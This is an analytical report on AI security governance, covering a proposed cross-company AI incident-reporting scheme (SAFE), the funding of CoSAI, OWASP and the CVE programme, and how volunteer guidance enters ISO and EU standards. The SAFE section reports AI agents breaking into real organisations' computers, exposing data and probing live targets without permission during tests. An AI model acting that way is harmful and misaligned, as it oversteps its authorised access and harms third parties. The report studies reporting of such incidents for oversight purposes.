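The alliance's political position is a more likely obstacle than the involvement of NVIDIA or the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all founded CoSAI with NVIDIA, and Google and OpenAI supported the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June to write criteria for testing and auditing AI systems. In its launch statement, the alliance asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warns against broad restrictions on them. A company can help CoSAI write about software supply chains without taking a side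 on open models, but that would be much harder in the alliance.

A neutral host can reassure companies that worry about who controls a project, but it can't help much if they disagree with the project's purpose. The alliance could probably attract more of the leading AI developers by separating its technical work from its lobbying, but members who joined because of the lobbying might then become less enthusiastic.

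Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected to the whole approach. In its *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, J.B. Branch called it an illusion that voluntary industry initiatives could replace government action. This objection is fair to the alliance's advice on regulation but weaker against its tools, which defenders can use whatever the law requires.

### Can rivals tell each other about their failures?

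A company that helps write a list of risks gives away some expertise. The alliance's first proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would go much further by requiring members to report their own failures to a body that includes their competitors. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting of the proposal, which the alliance published for comment on 4 August.

Members would report cases in which an AI system broke into someone else's computers, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report some near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report an event even if its model mistook a real server for a simulation.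 Members would have to keep the evidence, including prompts, the agent's actions and the credentials it used.

The draft sets several deadlines:

| Action | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary report, where appropriate | 30 days |
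| Report on repairs | 90 days |

According to Cybersecurity Dive's account of the draft, security, legal and investigative constraints could also limit the public report. The Hugging Face incident shows how quickly reports would be due. Hugging Face detected the break-in on Thursday 16 July. If SAFE had existed and OpenAI's clock had started that day, OpenAI would have owed a confidential report by 22 July, a public one by 15 August and an update on repairs by 14 October. OpenAI actually disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, so the first deadline would have changed little. Deadlines also can't help when a company hasn't noticed the problem.

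The main difficulty is that reporting an incident helps every company except the one that reports it. Suppose ten companies each have one incident. Reporting it costs a company $3 million in lawsuits and lost business, but saves each of the other nine $500,000. If everyone reports, each company saves $4.5 million and comes out $1.5 million ahead. But a company that keeps quiet while the others report comes out $4.5 million ahead, so all ten are tempted to keep quiet.

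SAFE could share its lessons only with members that report incidents. This would be hard to enforce, because a company that reports nothing may have had no incidents, and it would leave everyone else exposed. Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and a pilot, argues in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that reports should be confidential and lessons public, with narrow exceptions. He is probably right about the public interest, but public lessons remove one of the few rewards for taking part. Making reporting easier is a better solution than restricting the lessons.

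Aviation did this with a system that the alliance cites as its model. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which neither regulates them nor competes with their employers. NASA protects their identities, and pilots who report promptly get limited immunity for accidental violations. Accascina once used the system after he misheard an air traffic controller and strayed into restricted airspace.

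SAFE would copy the confidentiality but not the immunity, because the draft has no formal safe harbour (legal protection for companies that disclose an incident). Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. He may be right about security teams, which have long exchanged information about attackers, but lawyers may be less willing to share evidence that their own company's product attacked someone. A reader of Accascina's article pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft go astray even if the pilot doesn't report it, while AI companies can often keep an incident to themselves.

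US authorities said in 2014 that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and a 2015 act of Congress made explicit that such sharing doesn't violate antitrust law. But Just Security argues that the act doesn't cover the newer AI risks. The act is also temporary. Its original term ended in September 2025, and it lapsed for several weeks before Congress extended it. More importantly, protection from antitrust claims wouldn't stop a victim from suing over the break-in itself.

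The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises that no single vendor or part of the industry would control SAFE's findings. This matters because members could easily end up judging one another. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), reviewers would ask whether a cloud, data or tool supplier had undermined the controls a company relied on. That supplier might also be a member. A company would be more likely to report honestly if SAFE's own staff read the raw evidence and rivals saw only an anonymous summary. Governments would be observers without control. Accascina criticises the lack of any role for an international public institution. This could limit trust outside the countries where most members are based.

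Drafters also have their own interests. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA compared an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder. NVIDIA publishes software for tracing what happens in harnesses, so companies that need better records may use NVIDIA's software. The comparison is still good because investigators need those records. But people from companies with other approaches should help decide what counts as adequate evidence.

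In September SAFE was still a request for comments, and the alliance's home page didn't say when it would start accepting reports. The companies with the most relevant experience were also missing. OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models attacked real organisations during tests, and SecurityWeek later reported a similar admission from Google. OpenAI has since published its own framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six reports. Having its own framework lets OpenAI start immediately and control what it reveals, whereas SAFE would let outsiders compare incidents across companies.

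### What does a company give up when it donates its work?

Companies often speed up shared work by donating something they already built. Google gave CoSAI the risk data from its Secure AI Framework, and Cisco gave it CodeGuard, a set of security rules for AI coding assistants. The GenAI Security Project received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The Linux Foundation took on TRACE, a project to produce verifiable evidence of what an AI system does while it runs.

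A donor usually keeps its copyright and grants a broad licence, so it can still use the work in its own products. But it loses control of the version that everyone else uses. Once a neutral host holds the name and other companies' engineers can approve changes, the donor can't easily close the project, start charging for it or reject a rival's improvement. If Cisco wanted CodeGuard to recommend only Cisco products, for example, it would have to make its own copy and persuade people to use it.

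The donor also keeps its head start, because its engineers know the work best and often remain its main editors. The donor's categories may last even longer. If Google's risk data becomes the starting point for CoSAI's map of AI risks, people will probably argue more about individual entries than about whether Google divided the subject sensibly. A group should therefore ask for alternatives before it accepts a donation, while changing direction is still easy.

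Companies can benefit from work they donate even after they give up control of it. NVIDIA contributed OpenShell, which restricts what an AI agent can reach on a computer, and Okta is building its identity technology to work inside it. NVIDIA's own agent software becomes more useful as more companies build for OpenShell. Okta benefits too, because each new OpenShell user might also use Okta's technology.

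The word "contribution" can cover much weaker commitments. Hugging Face has offered the PyTorch Foundation, another neutral host, its Safetensors file format, which stores a model's weights without letting hidden code run. By contrast, SpaceXAI published the code of its Grok Build coding agent, which gave anyone the right to copy it but did not by itself give anyone else a say in the official version. In its announcement, NVIDIA presents both as part of the alliance's shared defences. Before building a product on such a contribution, a competitor should check who owns the name, who can approve changes and whether anyone outside the donor has ever approved one.

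## Who pays, and what does the money buy?

Volunteers write most of the text, but a standards body needs money for jobs that few volunteers want, such as running meetings, checking contracts and keeping a website online. CoSAI raises this money through dues that give the payer a vote. OWASP earns most of its income from conferences and offers project sponsors publicity rather than votes.

### What does it cost to run a standards body?

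The OWASP Foundation publishes unusually detailed accounts, which cover more than 275 projects and 250 local chapters, not just its two AI projects. Its unaudited *Management Report* (2025) lists $4.54 million in spending for 2025.

| Cost | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Conferences | $2,296,000 |
| Staff | $1,235,000 |
| Direct spending on projects | $263,000 |
| Software, internet and subscriptions | $206,000 |
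| Accounting | $122,000 |
| Local chapters | $113,000 |
| Legal work | $43,000 |
| Everything else | $264,000 |

Direct project spending included $62,000 for services such as design and translation, and $36,000 for travel. There is no separate line for editing, which volunteers mostly do, or for testing AI systems. The GenAI project uses some of its sponsorship for testing, including research on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

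Conferences brought in $3.41 million, about three-quarters of the foundation's income. After direct costs, they left $1.12 million, enough to cover nine-tenths of the staff bill. OWASP's *Staff* lists seven employees, including two who run events and one who supports projects. People who buy conference tickets and exhibition stands therefore pay for much of the help that volunteers get. This works well as long as the conferences do, but OWASP ended 2025 with only about four months' cash, so a cancelled event could quickly affect the projects.

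### How much is the unpaid work worth?

Nobody publishes the hours that volunteers give. The rough estimate below is for the OWASP AI Exchange, which credits 83 people, including three leaders. The hours and the $100 rate are assumptions.

| Group | People | Hours each per year | Total hours | Value at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 3 | 480 | 1,440 | $144,000 |
| Regular authors | 20 | 96 | 1,920 | $192,000 |
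| Occasional contributors | 60 | 10 | 600 | $60,000 |
| **Total** | **83** | | **3,960** | **$396,000** |

On these assumptions, the volunteers on one project give time worth 50% more than OWASP's direct spending on all its projects. The true figure could easily be half as large, since the credit list includes people who have stopped contributing, but that would still equal three-quarters of the spending. A leader who gives ten hours a week contributes time worth about $48,000 a year, which is more than any sponsor of the GenAI project pays. Losing one leader could therefore do more damage than losing a sponsor.

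Employers bear some of this cost. OASIS Open's *Join an Open Project* reports that most sponsors have several employees doing technical work besides the one on the board. If a large company lends CoSAI two engineers for one day a week, their time is worth about $77,000 a year, more than twice the company's basic dues.

### What do CoSAI's dues buy?

CoSAI sets annual dues by organisation size, with a higher "premier" level for companies that want more publicity and some control over spending (*Join Us*).

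| Sponsor | Annual dues |
|---|---|
| Non-profit trade associations, academic bodies, local government, and national agencies from developing economies | $1,300 |
| Under 10 staff | $2,600 |
| 10 to 99 staff | $6,300 |
| 100 to 499 staff | $12,500 |
| 500 to 1,999 staff | $19,000 |
| 2,000 staff or more | $31,500 |
| Premier, any size | $70,000 |

The dues pay for administration, legal management of contributions, collaboration tools, outreach and events. Every sponsor can take a seat on the governing board, and each organisation has one vote. The board approves specifications, chooses licences and decides when to send work to ISO or another formal organisation. Sponsors also get their logo on CoSAI's website, quotes in its press releases, and votes in OASIS. A sponsor must sign a licence agreement before joining a board meeting, and the agreement also covers what its representative says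 aloud.

Premier sponsors have the same single vote on the board, but they get more publicity, including an OASIS press release announcing their membership. If the board approves, they may also direct up to $20,000 of their dues to an extra service or activity, such as translating a paper, but they lose whatever they don't use within the year. Premier status costs a company with more than 2,000 employees $38,500 extra, or effectively $18,500 if it would have paid for $20,000 of extra services anyway.

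Equal votes favour small companies. A start-up with nine employees pays $2,600 for the same board vote that costs Google $70,000. The fees are less favourable to the organisations that CoSAI's board most lacks. A non-profit hospital with 3,000 employees doesn't fit the $1,300 category, so it would apparently pay $31,500, the same as a software company of that size. A hospital has no product to promote, so its managers would probably find the expense hard to justify.

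### How much does CoSAI raise?

CoSAI had more than 40 partner organisations by February 2026, according to OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026). SalesTechStar's article of the same title lists EY, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal, Snyk and Trend Micro among the premier sponsors Meta joined. The estimate below assumes ten premier sponsors, who would pay $700,000 in total, and thirty other partners.

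| Size of the other thirty sponsors | Their dues | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All have fewer than 10 employees | $78,000 | $778,000 |
| Half have 2,000 or more, half have 10–99 | $567,000 | $1,267,000 |
| All have 2,000 or more | $945,000 | $1,645,000 |

The middle row is the most plausible, so CoSAI probably raises about $1.3 million a year. This estimate comes from the price list, not CoSAI's accounts, and it would be too high if some partners pay nothing. In the middle case, the ten premier sponsors supply 55% of the money. They can't outvote the other thirty, but if several of them left together, CoSAI would have to cut its services or raise everyone else's dues.

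### What do OWASP's sponsors get?

OWASP launched a sponsorship programme for its project on large language models in November 2024 (OWASP, 2024). The first eleven sponsors included Palo Alto Networks, Snyk and several start-ups that sell AI security. The programme has two levels, gold and silver, and gives a $2,500 discount to start-ups with less than $30 million in venture funding (OWASP GenAI Security Project, *Sponsorship Comittment*). The table compares its prices with CoSAI's for three hypothetical companies.

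| Company | CoSAI, one board vote | OWASP GenAI silver, no vote | OWASP GenAI gold, no vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 employees | $31,500 | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| 300 employees | $12,500 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| 50 employees, discounted start-up | $6,300 | $7,500 | $22,500 |

The start-up would pay more for its logo at OWASP than for a vote at CoSAI. This suggests that young security companies value publicity highly, which makes sense because the people who read OWASP's lists also buy security products. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Become A Sponsor* lists benefits including a logo in every document the project produces, a dedicated web page and joint webinars. *OWASP Gen AI Security Project Announces Nine New Sponsors* (2025), published before a big security conference in April 2025, has a separate section for the new sponsors' quotes about their support.

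Start-ups are also an unstable source of income because larger companies buy them. By March 2026, at least five former sponsors had been bought, including Lakera (by Check Point) and Prompt Security (by SentinelOne). When a sponsor is bought, the new owner has 60 days to pay the difference between the old fee and the fee for a company of the new size. That helps for a year, but the buyer may not renew, especially if it already sponsors the project.

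The project requires every proposal for a GenAI initiative to include a version of the plan that costs nothing, so volunteers can continue if a sponsor leaves. This works well for a written guide but less well for research that needs computing power or paid testers, because the free version may have to rely on opinions instead of collecting data.

OWASP received $500,720 in donations for all its projects in 2025. If that figure includes sponsorship, the GenAI project raised at most that amount, which is well under half of CoSAI's likely income. The votes CoSAI gives its sponsors may explain some of the difference, but its sponsors also include far more of the world's richest technology companies.

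### When a sponsor is also an author and a listed vendor

A security company can sponsor the OWASP GenAI Security Project, send employees to help write its guidance, and appear in its product directory, the AI Security Solutions Landscape. In March 2026 the project announced eight new sponsors and an updated edition of the directory in the same press release (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026).

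Suppose a company sells a filter that checks every prompt before it reaches a model. One of its engineers writes a paragraph recommending such filters and adds it to a guide. The directory then creates a category for these filters and lists the company in it, and the company's logo appears in the guide. The engineer may sincerely believe that filters work, and may be right. But a customer who reads both the guide and the directory would see what looks like independent advice to buy the sponsor's product.

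Sponsorship buys no votes at OWASP, and the project promises that it "does not impact project governance". OWASP's *Conflict of Interest* (2024) binds volunteers as well as staff and directors, and violators can face sanctions. But a sponsor's employee can earn a binding vote by leading an initiative, because OWASP treats leaders as individuals. OWASP probably shouldn't exclude these employees from decisions, since many of the people who know most about these attacks work for security vendors.

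OWASP's advertising weakens its claim to neutrality. Its *Partnership Opportunities*, which offers corporate support for the whole foundation at $5,000 to $25,000 a year, lists "Shape Industry Standards" among the benefits. The OWASP AI Exchange, whose three sponsors sell AI security products, testing and training, also offers sponsors a part in developing guidelines, standards and regulations. Anyone can contribute to these projects for free, so this may only be careless marketing, but it encourages companies to think they are paying for influence.

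Mark Curphey, who founded OWASP, made a related criticism when he ran for its board. Dark Reading's *Is OWASP at Risk of Irrelevance?* reports that he wanted more openness about whether and how vendors are involved. Nobody has shown that a sponsor bought a place in the Top 10 or the directory, and $35,000 would be little reason to risk the goodwill of the hundreds of volunteers the project depends on. The more likely problem is that people who sell a type of product overestimate how much everyone needs it. The project could reduce this risk cheaply by marking sponsors in the directory, publishing its rules for inclusion, and asking people who don't work for vendors to choose the categories.

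### Does the foundation's money reach its projects?

In February 2023 a group of OWASP project leaders published an open letter to the foundation's board. OWASP's *February 2023 Public Board / Leaders' Meeting* (2023) records five demands. The leaders wanted a community plan with funding for the most important projects, better infrastructure, active management of projects and chapters, and a governance structure with more room for companies, governments and major sponsors. They also wanted money to pay developers and community managers, and estimated that their projects alone would need five to ten million dollars a year.

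OWASP couldn't have paid this from its existing income. Its total revenue in 2023 was $3.2 million, according to Impala's *The OWASP Foundation Inc*, mostly from events that were expensive to run. The letter was in effect a proposal to turn OWASP into a much larger fundraiser, like the Linux Foundation, so its signatories wanted to give sponsors a bigger role, which they thought was compatible with independence from vendors.

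Two board members, Curphey and Glenn ten Cate, had signed the letter. The board put it on the agenda of a public meeting in Dublin on 15 February, asked both men to lead a discussion of practical ways to meet the demands, and let project and chapter leaders ask questions. The minutes record no decision on the letter. In June, OWASP's *Board Summary* (2023) gave the director's view that the foundation needed to "constrain expenses and boost income", partly by seeking more corporate support.

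One of the projects behind the letter was ZAP, a free tool that scans websites for security flaws. Hundreds of thousands of companies and individuals used it, and many commercial services were built on it. But according to ZAP (2023), most of its small core team worked on it in their own time, while some competitors had a hundred or more people working on their products. In 2015, ZAP's leaders first discussed leaving OWASP.

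In August 2023 ZAP's leaders moved the project from OWASP to the Software Security Project, a new Linux Foundation initiative that paid two people to work on ZAP full time. They credited OWASP with giving the tool exposure and invitations to conferences worldwide, but complained that it had "struggled to support and invest in projects, especially big projects". The move didn't solve ZAP's funding problem for long. In September 2024 Checkmarx, a company that sells security testing, hired ZAP's leaders to work on the tool, which remained open source.

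OWASP has grown since the letter, but its direct spending on projects has not.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | $4,341,000 | $4,595,000 |
| Donations for projects | $235,000 | $501,000 |
| Direct spending on projects | $290,000 | $263,000 |
| Projects' share of all spending | 8.0% | 5.8% |

The 2024 totals match the audited accounts in OWASP's *Financial Statements and Independent Auditors' Report*. OWASP spent more on projects that year than donors gave for them. In 2025 it spent only about half of what they gave, but $209,000 of the donations arrived in December, too late to spend. Donations in the other eleven months were only slightly higher than the year's project spending, so the 2025 gap is only weak support for the letter's complaint. The table leaves out staff time, such as that of a director whose job includes finding "sustainable funding mechanisms" for projects.

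The 2026 accounts will be a better test, because OWASP should have spent much of the December money by then. Donors who gave to a particular cause have a reason to check them, since OWASP keeps 10% of a restricted gift for administration and can use any unspent balance for other purposes after one year. A project that received $35,000 would have $31,500 left and a strong incentive to spend it quickly, which could be awkward for volunteers who want to save for a large piece of research.

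The dispute matters more for a tool like ZAP than for a document, because a scanner stops working properly if nobody updates it, while a guide to AI threats only becomes dated. As the GenAI project takes on more software and specifications to maintain, it may need the full-time staff that ZAP's team wanted.

### Grants and philanthropy

Grants can pay for drafting without giving a vendor anything to advertise. The SL5 Task Force is a project inside a US charity, so it can accept tax-deductible gifts and foundation grants. It has its own technical staff, who can write requirements full time. Its main page doesn't list its donors or budget, which makes it hard to judge whether a funder has influenced the draft. It calls its work a "sprint", which suits grants that last a year or two, but keeping a standard up to date for ten years would need steadier funding.

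OWASP has received little money from philanthropy. In 2024 it spent $8,000 on writing grant applications and received $7,500 in grants, and in 2025 it received none. An application can take more than a year to succeed, so the effort may not have been wasted. But a foundation with seven employees has little time to apply for grants, and many funders prefer new projects to routine maintenance.

### What happens when a government pays?

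The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the programme under contract, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) funds it. Volunteers would struggle to sustain the amount of daily work involved. More than 67,000 new entries had appeared in 2026 by mid-September, and *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported a forecast of 96,000 for the year, partly because AI helps researchers find flaws faster.

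In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE vulnerability database was about to expire with no renewal in place. Existing entries would have stayed online, but MITRE would have stopped adding new ones after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). Public advisories about new flaws and security tools that rely on CVE numbers would gradually have become less useful.

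CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last minute. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* put the contract's value at $57.8 million and quoted a MITRE vice president who said CISA had "identified incremental funding". CISA later insisted there had been "no funding issue", only a problem with contract administration. The difference mattered little to users, since a late signature could also have stopped the work.

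The CVE programme's funding is no longer in immediate danger. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026), which advises the programme, heard that funding would not suddenly drop when the extension ended in March. CISA and MITRE then agreed a new contract. According to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), the programme used to compete for whatever was left in CISA's budget but now seems to have a protected place in it. That account relies on people familiar with the arrangement because the contract is secret. MITRE has refused to show it even to a board member who repeatedly asked.

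A protected budget line still gives the CVE programme less protection than a law would. In the summer of 2026 Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member, wrote for runZero that CISA funds the programme year by year. He described a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill that would write the programme into law and let it keep unspent money beyond the end of the year and accept foreign contributions. The amendment would also let CISA's director appoint many of the board's members. Beardsley liked the idea of a board with real authority, but worried that formal US control could drive other countries to build their own catalogues.

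The House of Representatives had not voted on the amendment by August. That month, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officials were warning against rules so rigid that the programme could not adapt. In September CISA proposed its own reforms to the programme's governance, participation, data systems and records. CVE has money for now but still depends on one government agency. Some European organisations had already begun to prepare for another crisis, and the EU's cybersecurity agency has launched its own system for identifying vulnerabilities.

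An AI security body with one government funder could face the same problem, even if the contract is generous. It could protect itself by keeping several months' costs in reserve, publishing the contract's end date, and letting other organisations copy its data and continue the work. OWASP and CoSAI already allow copying under their licences. A reserve is harder to build because sponsors and agencies usually prefer to pay for something they can announce.

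## How does volunteer work enter formal standards and law?

Volunteers who worry that their project won't last can try to place their text with an organisation that is likely to outlive it. ISO and IEC, and their European counterparts CEN and CENELEC, have permanent staff, paying customers and close links with governments. A list of threats included in one of their standards can influence auditors and regulators years after the volunteers who wrote it have moved on.

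### What does formal status add?

The biggest gain from formal standardisation is legal effect. In the EU, legislators set the goals a product must meet and standards organisations describe how to meet them, according to CEN and CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026). A standard becomes harmonised if the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Council of the EU's *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act* states that companies that follow a harmonised standard may presume their systems meet the legal requirements it covers.

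Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act treats as high-risk, and both take the same precautions against data poisoning. One follows a harmonised standard, so regulators presume its precautions are adequate. The other follows the OWASP AI Exchange and has to show regulators that its precautions are adequate, so it will probably spend more on lawyers.

Formal status also helps with procurement. US agencies have to prefer standards from consensus bodies, and any buyer can more easily defend a contract that cites a numbered edition than one that cites a website whose text may change. A numbered edition also stays the same even if every volunteer who worked on it leaves.

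Volunteers give up speed when their work goes through formal standards bodies. Anyone can propose a correction to the AI Exchange today, whereas ISO and IEC took four years to produce ISO/IEC 27090, their standard on AI security. *AI security standard 27090*, a commentary on the independent website ISO27001security, attributes such delays to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree. That effort also makes the result widely acceptable, so it would be hard to remove the delay without losing that acceptance.

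They also lose control of the text, because national delegations decide what stays in. Readers then have to pay for it. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, charges at least €149.80 for the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity. The final draft of ISO/IEC (2026) 27090 cost at least €233.60, while the AI Exchange's 383 pages are free. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission should have released four harmonised standards to campaigners who asked for them, because such standards form part of EU law. The ruling may help citizens who request a particular document, but companies still generally buy their copies.

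### How the AI Exchange got a seat

From early on, the OWASP AI Exchange planned to finish version 1.0 and then contribute it to at least ISO/IEC 27090 and the standards for the AI Act.

The Exchange waived all rights to its text, which removed one obstacle to its use in formal standards. CEN and CENELEC reserve all rights in their drafts for their national members, so they could hardly accept text under a licence like the OWASP GenAI Security Project's, which requires anyone who shares the text to do so on the same open terms. The Exchange's own version stays free, whatever the standards organisations charge for theirs.

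Someone still had to bring the text into formal standards work. Rob van der Veer, who founded the Exchange and worked for the software consultancy Software Improvement Group, was already active there. He was the lead author of ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle of AI systems, and worked on ISO/IEC 27090, according to his *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (2024). He also represented the Netherlands in the cybersecurity working group of JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC created in 2021 to write AI standards. The working group drafts the security standard for the AI Act and exchanges work with the ISO group responsible for 27090.

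This arrangement was fragile. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary* (2024), a May email to OWASP's board, van der Veer wrote that OWASP's involvement had "depended completely on my personal involvement". If he had changed jobs or the Dutch delegation had replaced him, OWASP would have lost its access. Some people at CEN and CENELEC had also asked about OWASP's status, and its role "wasn't always taken seriously" because it isn't an official standards organisation.

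OWASP therefore applied in January 2024 to become a liaison, an outside body that may read a formal committee's drafts and propose text. CEN and CENELEC's national members approved the request after about six weeks. OWASP then signed an agreement, but in early July it was still waiting for confirmation that its signature had arrived. Van der Veer expected the committee to start treating the material as input from a recognised partner rather than something "Rob and his team" had prepared. He could also bring colleagues to meetings or send one in his place.

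OWASP pays about $700 a year for each working group it joins. Van der Veer pointed out three other groups, on management systems, security evaluation and product security, that might suit other OWASP projects. Joining all three as well as the AI group would cost about $2,800 a year. One expert who spent four hours a week on a single group would contribute time worth about $20,800 a year at $100 an hour. The fee is unlikely to keep volunteer bodies out, but a shortage of people with enough time may.

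OWASP's board ran into this problem in the summer of 2024, when it decided to set up a project to coordinate its links with standards organisations. Van der Veer asked to stay out of it because he was already attending two committees and coordinating fifty experts at the Exchange. He recommended two other people and offered to brief the committee chairs so that OWASP's projects could deal with them directly. OWASP now also has a group meant to connect its practical guidance with ISO's policy frameworks, according to OWASP's *ISO Liaison Working Group*.

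### What can a liaison do?

A liaison can read the drafts of the groups it joins, propose text and attend meetings, but it usually cannot vote. In CEN and CENELEC, members from 34 countries cast the votes that decide whether a draft becomes a standard. A draft passes only if enough members vote for it and those members represent enough of the population. So if OWASP thinks a requirement is useless, it has to persuade national delegations to vote against it.

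Confidentiality is another limit, and it is awkward for a project that edits its guide in public. All standards in progress at JTC 21 are confidential, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce. Van der Veer could show the committee anything the Exchange had written, but he couldn't post the committee's draft on Slack for feedback. This may be why the Exchange recruited its seventeen reviewers for the AI Act standard in the summer of 2026, when the draft was open for public comment.

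JTC 21 gives liaison status to groups other than OWASP, including COBALT, an EU-funded research project on cybersecurity certification, which received it in early 2026. The committee had 195 eligible participants when it surveyed them in 2025, so OWASP is one of many contributors.

Volunteer bodies have a better chance of influencing a standard if they join early. Van der Veer told the board in 2024 that two groups working on other EU laws were probably too far along to influence. In September 2025 CEN and CENELEC postponed any new AI proposals that weren't part of the Commission's request (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). A month later CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked JTC 21 to have a small group of "already-active experts" finish six of its most delayed drafts before the working groups gave their final comments. This probably saved time, but a volunteer body that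 joined that autumn would have had little chance to change those drafts.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group outside the committee, complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency and inclusiveness of standard-setting for the AI Act, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry. Giving OWASP a seat brings in more practitioners but does little to help the public see who proposed what.

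### How much of the text came from the Exchange?

The OWASP AI Exchange has repeatedly claimed to have influenced formal standards. In February 2024, van der Veer wrote in slides that JTC 21 had adopted its content "verbatim" for the AI Act. A year later, in *OWASP's role in standardization* (2025), van der Veer told the board that the Exchange had successfully contributed its security framework to ISO/IEC 27090 and the European standard. On its home page, the Exchange now describes its guide as having "shaped" both.

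All these claims come from van der Veer or the project he founded. The 2025 email was also a publicity plan, proposing a story about how OWASP's practitioners keep standards from being "made in an ivory tower". He knows the committee's work firsthand, so his account deserves some weight, but it isn't independent evidence.

The dates make the claim of verbatim adoption less impressive. According to DIN, the current European project, prEN 18282, began on 5 November 2024, nine months after the slides, so whatever JTC 21 had adopted by February 2024 must have been in an earlier working text. The working group approved a draft and sent it to the Commission and EU countries for consultation in February 2025. The public draft didn't appear until May 2026, so the group had plenty of time to rewrite the Exchange's sentences.

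The subjects overlap a good deal. The table compares the threats the Exchange listed in February 2024 with the contents of the two standards. The column for ISO/IEC 27090 is based on the description in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, and the last column is based on the table of contents and definitions in CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026).

| Threat | AI Exchange, 2024 | ISO/IEC 27090 | prEN 18282 |
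|---|---|---|---|
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evasion (inputs that cause mistakes) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revealing training data through a model's answers | Yes | Yes | Under confidentiality attacks |
| Model theft | Yes | Yes | Under confidentiality attacks |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Defined, but no heading of its own |
| Attacks hidden in a model's output | Yes | Yes | No heading of its own |

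This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these threats were well known to researchers before the Exchange existed. The detailed resemblance to 27090 is slightly stronger evidence. That standard has an annex that maps attacks to life-cycle stages and to the assets they harm, and van der Veer's slides contained a table organised in much the same way. But the influence could have run in either direction, since work on both the Exchange and 27090 began in 2022 and van der Veer took part in both. ISO/IEC 27090 also draws on ISO/IEC 5338, so some of his influence may have come through his formal standards work and not through OWASP.

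The structure of prEN 18282 comes mainly from the AI Act. Article 15(5) calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The draft has a heading for each of these five problems and, under each, a subheading for each of the five verbs. Any committee with the same assignment might have produced a similar outline. If the Exchange shaped this standard, it more likely did so through the advice under the headings.

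The law's list also fits poorly with what OWASP's volunteers worry about most. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications. In prEN 18282, threats to generative AI take up about one of the roughly twelve pages on security measures. Some of the advice on evasion may also apply to prompt injection, but the committee had to give most of its space to the problems legislators named.

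CEN and CENELEC took the definition of a data poisoning attack in their draft European standard from a draft of ISO 27090, changing a few words. If the Exchange had influenced that definition, its work would have entered the European draft through ISO, with no mention of OWASP.

It's reasonable to conclude that the Exchange contributed to both standards, but there is no good basis for saying whether it supplied 5% of the words or half. The lack of a credit would prove little, since the Exchange gave up any right to one. A researcher could settle the question by comparing the Exchange's dated public versions with the committees' successive drafts, but most of those drafts aren't public.

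### Where the two standards stand

ISO/IEC 27090 is finished, and prEN 18282 was still a draft in the summer of 2026.

| Stage | ISO/IEC 27090 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Work began | 2022 | November 2024 |
| Public enquiry | April to July 2025 | May to July 2026 |
| Final draft | March 2026 | Needed only if there is a final vote |
| Publication | 14 October 2026 | Planned for 12 January 2027 |

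ISO/IEC 27090 describes threats to AI systems, their consequences, and ways to detect and reduce them. It gives about a page of advice on each threat. Despite its formal status, it is guidance and not a specification. ISO27001security criticises it for largely ignoring accidents and insiders. The standard's publication does not directly change anyone's duties under the AI Act.

The European draft goes further, requiring testing and documentation as well as security measures. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider can use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The draft applies to high-risk systems, though providers of other systems can use it too.

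CEN and CENELEC opened the public enquiry on 7 May 2026, and each country set its own deadline for comments. ISS's *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026) shows that Serbia planned to close on 6 July. Germany's deadline was 15 July. The project records with these dates were written before voting ended, so they don't include the result of the vote.

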